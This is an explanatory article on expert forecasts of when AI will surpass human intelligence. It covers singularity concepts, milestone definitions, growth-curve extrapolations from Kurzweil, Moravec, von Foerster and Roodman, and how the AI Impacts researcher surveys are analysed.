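# When AI will surpass human intelligence: expert forecasts and the dispute over whether a singularity can be dated

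## What is being dated

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world so fast, or so deeply, that existing models of the future fail. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have all published dates for it, or for some step on the way to it, such as AI that matches people at most cognitive work. By late 2026, those dates ranged from "it has begun" to the second half of the century. They differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology is moving, and partly because people use one name for different events. Nobody can tell how much each reason contributes without first defining the events.

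### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined or not well behaved. For example, 1/x has no value at zero and grows without limit as x shrinks towards it. Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician and computing pioneer, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir, and it doesn't mention thinking machines or give a date.

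The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

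I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument also requires that designers improve at least as fast as better designs become harder to find. Much of the modern dispute is about that premise. Good's definition of ultraintelligence covers every intellectual activity, but his argument relies only on skill at machine design. A machine that was superb at designing AI and mediocre at law or poetry would be enough to start the process, which is why several forecasts now concentrate on how well AI does AI research.

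Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined the two ideas and popularized them. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge suspected that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. Almost all of today's forecasts are about computers, but Vinge did not insist that the intellect be artificial. Besides computers that "wake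 up", he listed large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain.

### Three meanings of "when?"

By 2007 people were using "singularity" to mean so many things that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the word's users into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one, and the question "when?" means something different for each.

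The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when it will cross a given threshold. The date is the year in which a curve reaches a chosen level, and nothing in particular need happen then. Suppose that computing power per dollar doubles every two years and now stands at a thousandth of the level that a forecaster equates with a human brain. Ten doublings close the gap, so the date is twenty years away. If the right level is really ten times higher, the date is less than seven years later. Even large errors in the threshold therefore move the date relatively little, as long as the curve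 holds and the threshold measures the right thing.

Vinge's event-horizon school dates the singularity to the arrival of the first mind smarter than any human. It argues that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that a future produced by other minds would differ in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can foresee what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent, so everything after its creation is unpredictable. Whether anyone can predict when it will be created is a separate question.

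The third school, the intelligence explosion, is Good's and Yudkowsky's. It holds that intelligence makes technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, a single initial improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round brings more than a hundred times as many improvements as the first, and only physical limits stop the growth. Dating the explosion therefore means identifying when the average passes one. Because that average describes a whole research process, it could pass one before any single machine surpassed people in general, and researchers might recognise this only afterwards.

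In Yudkowsky's account, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. An adherent of the event horizon must object that no such description is possible, and an adherent of the explosion that the old curve would be far too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. A smooth curve may still give a date for the arrival itself, but nobody who holds the strong form of either rival view can consistently use the same curve to date later events.

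Yudkowsky also mentions an older usage, from an FAQ kept by the futurist Extropian movement, in which the singularity is the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He dismisses it as a definition without an argument. It would also place the singularity at the end of the process Good described, while the other meanings place it near the start.

### The milestones

Most forecasters date milestones with a stated test rather than "the singularity" itself. Several of the most precise tests come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, puts one of these tests in plainer words. Two more come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey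 of 2,778 AI researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a standing panel, gives a usable test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The broadest milestone comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) introduced it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The table lists the milestones in rough order of difficulty.

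| Milestone | The test | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI alone does an AI developer's coding as productively as its human coders would without AI | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
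| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
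| Transformative AI | AI brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one | Karnofsky |
| Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |

The Automated Coder and the SAR concern AI research alone. The SAR also needs "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI that can code but lacks taste runs experiments faster without running better ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, both tests imagine the AI "dropped into" a present-day company, with 5% of the company's computing power for the coder and 1% for the researcher. The model uses a present-day company because human staff with ever better AI tools would otherwise keep raising the standard the AI has to meet.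 The SAR test has, however, changed under the same name. The group's earlier version required an AI to match the project's best researchers if they were thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous, while the 2025 version requires it only to match the researchers themselves.

AGI is the loosest term on the list. The AI Futures Project has "basically" abandoned it except as a vague way to refer to all the milestones together. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a four-part definition, which *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises as both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do most remote jobs might fail to meet the definition because it includes general robotic ability. Another might meet it but be unable to do most of those jobs, since the definition leaves out long projects and new scientific insight.

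TED-AI also differs from HLMI in its treatment of physical work and cost. The detailed test for TED-AI is whether AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. The AI need not do all those jobs at once, as long as half the country's AI computing power could run any tenth of them. HLMI covers every task, including physical tasks such as wiring a house, and requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker. TED-AI could therefore exist for years before HLMI if robots were not capable enough or chips were too expensive. Grace and colleagues did exempt work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

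The table lists FAOL below HLMI because the surveyed researchers placed it decades later. There is little logical reason for this order. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Transformative AI is hard to place in any such order because it is defined by its effect on the world, while the other terms are defined by abilities. A date for it has to include the years that firms and governments take to adopt the technology. But weaker AI in very wide use might transform an economy before any machine met the test for HLMI. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous.

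The meaning of "twice the margin" in the last row depends on how ability is measured. For a related milestone, an AI researcher of superintelligent quality, the AI Futures Project uses standard deviations, which measure spread within the human population. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above its median researcher, the AI must be six above the best, or nine above the median. No human is that capable, so the test is hard to apply even though it is precisely defined. Forecasters call the period between automated AI research and superintelligence "takeoff". In the group's simulations, it sometimes lasts months and sometimes stalls until more computing power is available, so knowing when an intelligence explosion starts does not establish when it ends.

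### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Forecasters usually report a few points from this probability distribution. The median is the year when the probability reaches 50%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%.

A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, she gives it a 25% chance of coming by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2065. Even assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, she puts half of the probability outside the thirty years from 2035 to 2065, so an arrival in 2033 or 2070 would hardly prove her wrong. A headline will say that she expects AGI in 2045, which is a stronger claim than she made.

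Her 2045 date also assumes that AGI happens at all. Her overall chance of AGI by 2045 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For her overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between her second and third marks. If she spreads the probability evenly between those marks, that happens in 2055, so either year could be reported as her median. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel in this two-step form, first for the chance before 2100 and then for the year if it happens. The event it asks about is most panel members agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen later than AGI itself.

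Her later marks lie further apart than her earlier ones. Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way, because a future event can't arrive before today but can be delayed indefinitely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, forecasting the Automated Coder in late 2025, put his 10% mark five years before his median and his 90% mark more than fifty years after it. Surveys build their curves from a handful of such points. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers, and averaged the curves. Their band from 25% to 75% shows how unsure the respondents are about the future. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the average opinion but would not reduce that uncertainty.

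Many dates also depend on assumptions about the world. Grace and colleagues told the respondents who dated HLMI to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the invented forecaster's figures rest on a similar assumption, but she sees a one in four chance of a ban that would last past 2045, her 40% for that year drops to 30% once she includes that risk, even though her view of the technology hasn't changed.

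Anyone can write down such a curve and do consistent arithmetic with it, even with little evidence. That leaves the questions of which date the evidence best supports, once a forecaster has named the milestone and the conditions, and whether the evidence can support any date at all.

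## Dates read off long growth curves

Many dates that people still quote come from trends spanning decades or even millennia. The argument for this method is that an overall trend can be predictable even when the individual advances behind it are not. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the inventions that would make computing cheaper, yet its price fell along a fairly smooth curve throughout the century. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plots the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that counted the 1890 US census. The curve spans five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. After a century of such growth, anyone who expects the trend to end next year needs to give a reason.

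Kurzweil attributes the growth to people using each generation of technology to build the next. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Because computing power then grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. He adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the doubling time shrink. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

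### Matching the brain

Dating human-level AI from a price curve requires an estimate of how much computing a human mind needs. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina, whose work robot vision programs could roughly copy. He took the retina to process about ten images a second, each of a million points. His programs needed about 100 instructions per point, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that it needs 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998) extended the price trend and predicted that cheap machines would have that much power in the 2020s.

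Moravec had been making such forecasts since 1974, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) is his own account of how they changed.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories receive | In about 20 years |
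| Mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for the book *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates depended on somebody paying for a giant machine, and nobody did. As late as 1978, Moravec's article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* held that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years. Between the last two forecasts, the computing requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, so each dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing power. The date hardly moved because computing prices had started to fall faster.

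The link from hardware to intelligence is weaker. By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded the ten trillion operations of the *Mind Children* estimate, and none of them thought like a person. Moravec pointed out that roboticists couldn't use those machines, and he held that AI improves as fast as AI researchers' hardware does. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published an exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware he meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed itself up by firing most of its staff and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the fastest machine available to any researcher, forecasts shouldn't be based on when a $1,000 computer arrives.

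### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His 2001 curve projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, the 200-fold difference changes the date by less than eight years.

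Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its design. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book. The book gives 2029 as the year by which a machine will pass a Turing test, conversing so well that judges take it for a person. Kurzweil repeated that date, and 2045 for the singularity, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). But his prediction for 2029 has become broader. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes him as expecting AI by then to "do everything that any human being can do", which is much closer to HLMI than to holding a conversation.

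The 2029 date depends partly on software, and no price curve supports that part of the forecast. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen criticized it, arguing that the software needs breakthroughs nobody can foresee. Forecasters who fit curves to AI benchmarks try to avoid this problem by measuring AI's ability directly.

Kurzweil dates the singularity by extrapolating the growth in computing power per dollar. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases add 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of ten billion human brains at the book's lower figure of 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil places the singularity later, when one year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he expects in 2045.

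Kurzweil chose a billion because he judged it large enough to count as a break in history, not because the mathematics singles it out. An exponential has a finite value in every year, and so does a curve whose doubling time shrinks in the way he describes. He himself says that growth rates "remain finite" and only look infinite to people who can't keep up.

The date depends less on the threshold than on how fast the curve rises. A billionfold rise takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows less than fifteen years for them, or about one every six months. Lowering the threshold from a billion to a million would make his date about five years earlier. But if capacity doubled once a year, the pace he reported for computing per dollar in 2001, it wouldn't reach his threshold until the early 2060s. If it doubled every two years, it would take until the 2090s.

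### Growth that reaches infinity

Some growth curves do contain a singularity in the mathematician's sense. In exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, the growth rate is the constant k. The solution, x = x₀eᵏᵗ, is finite at every time t. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with size. Let it equal kxᵃ, with a greater than zero, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = kx¹⁺ᵃ

Dividing both sides by x¹⁺ᵃ and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

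x⁻ᵃ = x₀⁻ᵃ − akt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time

T = 1/(akx₀ᵃ)

As x⁻ᵃ approaches zero, x grows without limit, so T is the date of the singularity. The growth rate at the start is g = kx₀ᵃ, so T = 1/(ag).

If a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, with a = 1, then T = 1/0.02 = 50 years and x = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years.

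| Years from now | Exponential growth at 2% | Hyperbolic growth starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

The date comes from the curve, so the forecaster does not choose a threshold. But the forecaster must estimate *a* from past data, and the date is sensitive to that estimate. With *a* = 0.5, the fifty years become a hundred.

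### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind has just passed. It comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* in 1960. In most species, competition increases as numbers rise, which slows growth. They suggested that a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate, and more of them might be better at producing what they need and fending off dangers. They expressed this with the hyperbolic equation, taking *x* as the number of people, and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The fitted value of *a* was very close to 1, and the curve reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years.

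Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. According to a *Science* news report relayed in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he looked near the middle of that range and found a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday. Annoyed demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

Yet the formula did well for three decades. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, reports that it gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were 3 billion, and about 5.0 billion for 1990, a level the world had passed by 1987. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found in a retrospective essay that the formula beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. It later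 failed badly, giving 26.6 billion for 2020 and more than 200 billion for doomsday itself, against a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion for 2026.

The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But population was growing more slowly than the curve from about 1980 at the latest. Because a is close to 1, the curve's growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the years remaining, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% around 1980 and 2.9% in 1993. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The population had been slightly above the curve, so it took another decade or so to fall visibly below it.

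Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. Pielke links the choice to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a deliberate policy to halve the birth rate, and SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it partly to prompt action before finite resources forced growth to slow. Birchenall is more critical and warns against extrapolating from exceptional times. He calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

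### World output and 2047

Economic output might still follow such a curve even though population did not. Output is arguably a better measure of a society's capacity to invent, and many people can use the same idea at once, unlike a tool. Roodman, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. In the first generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth has accelerated from fourfold in the first generation to ninefold in the second, with no push from outside.

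Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, adding random shocks to allow for disruptions such as the Black Death. The shocks make the timing vary so widely that, of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is practically zero.

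Roodman says that near-certainty holds only within the model, because his ranges leave out the possibility that the model has the wrong form. He also tested how well it would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in 90% of the simulations, so the industrial revolution looks like a break with the earlier pattern, and all four points since 1990 were lower than the model predicted. Output can't become infinite, so something the model omits must eventually limit growth. For instance, new ideas take time to spread, and growth can use up natural resources. When Roodman added resources to a simpler model without the shocks, the explosion turned into a collapse. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long term. Roodman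 treats another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, as a real possibility, but does not commit himself to 2047.

The recent slowdown affects the date more than it first appears to, because world output in 2019 was still near Roodman's smooth curve while its growth rate was well below the rate the curve implies. Population was in much the same position around 1980. On the curve, output is $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies that a is about 0.56. By the formula T = 1/(ag), a singularity 28 years after 2019 then requires growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. At that rate and with the same a, the date moves to the late 2060s, and if growth no longer rises with size at all, there is no date.

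Davidson (2021) offers the best defence of the long trend in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. For ten thousand years, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. When richer families began to have fewer children, more output stopped leading to more people, which would explain why income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. AI that could replace human workers would restore the link between output and ideas, because an economy can turn output into more machines. If Davidson is right, history is good evidence about what would follow such AI, but a forecaster needs other evidence for when it will arrive. It also means that 2047 lends little support to Kurzweil's 2045. The first is the year when a curve of world output becomes infinite, the second is the year when a curve of computing power reaches a chosen level,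 and plausible changes in growth rates move both by decades.

### The S-curve objection

Critics of Kurzweil more often object that growth in any one technology slows as it nears a limit, forming an S-shaped curve. The standard equation is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/L), where x is the quantity that grows and L is its ceiling. While x is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and its ceiling is a thousand times its present size. Its growth rate today is only a thousandth lower than it would be without a ceiling, which is too small a difference to detect in real data. Ten years later, it is about halfway to the ceiling and growing at about half the original rate.

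In 2002, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis fitted both kinds of curve to lists of milestones in cosmic and human history. He preferred the S-curve and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that technologies have so far followed S-curves, and that when one levels off, sometimes another takes over and sometimes progress meets a hard limit.

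Kurzweil agrees that no single technology keeps improving exponentially, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he claims that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limits, so a series of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. He counted at least four such shifts in the history of computing and expected the next to be to three-dimensional chips. He estimated that physical limits on computation will not matter this century.

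Four handovers from one computing technology to the next are decent evidence that successors tend to appear, but weak evidence that the next one will arrive on time. A decade of stagnation between two technologies would move Kurzweil's date from 2045 to the mid-2050s. The population curve also failed in a way that neither Kurzweil nor his critics allow for here. Farming technology kept improving, much as von Foerster had expected, but population growth slowed because people wanted smaller families, not because it hit a ceiling. Kurzweil's curve similarly depends on buyers continuing to spend more on computing. Moravec's first two dates failed because nobody would pay for the machine.

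## Dates from surveys and forecasting panels

Organizers of surveys and forecasting panels ask many informed people when AI will surpass human intelligence, or how likely it is to do so by a given date, and combine the answers. This method uses AI researchers' own expectations, which growth curves leave out.

Pooling forecasts helps partly because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 400 researchers each miss the true date by about 20 years, some too early and some too late, and their errors are independent. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so here it is about 20 ÷ √400, or one year. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. If an outdated view of the field leads all 400 to answer ten years too late, their average will also be ten years too late, and surveying 4,000 more people with the same view won't correct it.

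In *FAQ*, Grace defends the AI Impacts surveys, which she leads, on more practical grounds. Governments already act on guesses about the pace of AI whenever they decide to rush or regulate a technology. Without a trustworthy model, she argues, the guesses of many people who know the field are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't think the dates are highly reliable, and Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting.

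### From 2,778 questionnaires to one year

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone whose contact details it could find among the past year's authors at six leading AI research venues. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered payment and sent many reminders, and 15% took part. It assigned questions to participants at random. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers, got 1,714 answers. The one about full automation of labour (FAOL), where machines could do the same for every occupation, got 774.

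Each respondent supplied three points on a probability curve. Half were asked how many years it would take for the event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others were asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Three points are not a curve, so the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of lopsided curves that start today and trail off slowly into the future. The probability density at *t* years from now is

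f(t) = tᵏ⁻¹ · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θᵏ)

where *k* sets the shape, *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The analysts chose *k* and *θ* to make the squared gaps between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's as small as possible. The median answers for HLMI under fixed probabilities, for example, were 5, 20 and 50 years. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50, which is a good fit.

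The analysts combined the curves by averaging everyone's probability for each future year. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%, even if nobody gave that year a probability near 50%. For example, if four researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 80%, 20% and 5%, the average is 50%.

Averaging the years themselves would be worse. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the raw 2023 answers and found that the mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000, because a few people had entered enormous numbers. The median was 70 years.

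Survey forecasts depend heavily on whether the question fixes the probabilities or the years, even though both versions describe the same curve. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years reached even odds of HLMI in 2040, 17 years out, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities reached them in 2057, 34 years out. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in its earlier surveys, and it gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The headline date of 2047 is thus a compromise between two groups of similar people whose answers differed because of the question's wording.

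### Four surveys in eight years

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2016 entry for FAOL is instead the median of the raw answers, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away (median answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
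| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then became thirteen years earlier over about a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. AI Impacts also widened its pool from two venues to six in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Of the two question wordings used in 2023, even the one that produced the longer wait, 34 years, gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast.

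However, the same researchers had hardly changed their forecasts for particular tasks. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date became one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. If people based their HLMI dates on their expectations about tasks, the two would probably have moved more closely together. It seems more likely that the events of 2023 changed a general impression of how far off human-level AI was.

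AI Impacts published the most recent round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and dropped those from people it had invited by mistake. The answers date from the end of 2024, 21 months before publication. That is a long time in this field, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would answer now.

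The wording effect makes the forecast dates themselves less reliable than the trend between surveys. AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions each time, and if the wording shifts the answers by the same amount in every survey, comparing surveys cancels the bias. Researchers' sharp move towards earlier dates after 2022 is therefore better established than the specific dates of 2047 or 2042.

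### What a different analysis changes

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data with different choices at each step. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points, took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
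|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published median for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than in his rerun.)

The curve-fitting matters least because its errors, though sometimes large for individual respondents, nearly disappear in the aggregate. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but not always the third. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

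Taking the median matters much more. Suppose five people give FAOL a chance of 2%, 3%, 5%, 60% and 90% by some year. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. In the real answers for 2040 and 2060, most people are likewise near zero and a few are very confident, so the mean is higher than the typical respondent's estimate. For distant years the mean is lower than the typical estimate, because a minority still give low odds. This explains why the combined forecast in the table reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either question does alone, which could not result from mixing the two sets of answers alone.

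Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. The mean gives more weight to a confident minority, which is sensible only if they know something and aren't just overconfident. He is more confident that it helps to show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. The researchers seem unaware of this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

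Instead of a single median year, Adamczewski would report that researchers think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20%) and likely by 2103 (80%). This range is harder to quote than 2047 but describes the data much better.

### Why every job comes 69 years after every task

He merged the two questions because he thinks they cover more or less the same thing. Yet the FAOL date was 69 years after the HLMI date in 2023, and 56 years after it in the December 2024 survey. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from differences between the groups who answered them. The statistical method doesn't create the gap either, since it also appears in the raw answers under fixed probabilities, where the median answer was 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL.

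Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and FAOL dates differ, but they list several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have taken "occupations" to include physical work and "tasks" to mean mental work. Others may have dated the adoption of the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. AI Impacts also introduced the two questions differently. Before dating FAOL, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.

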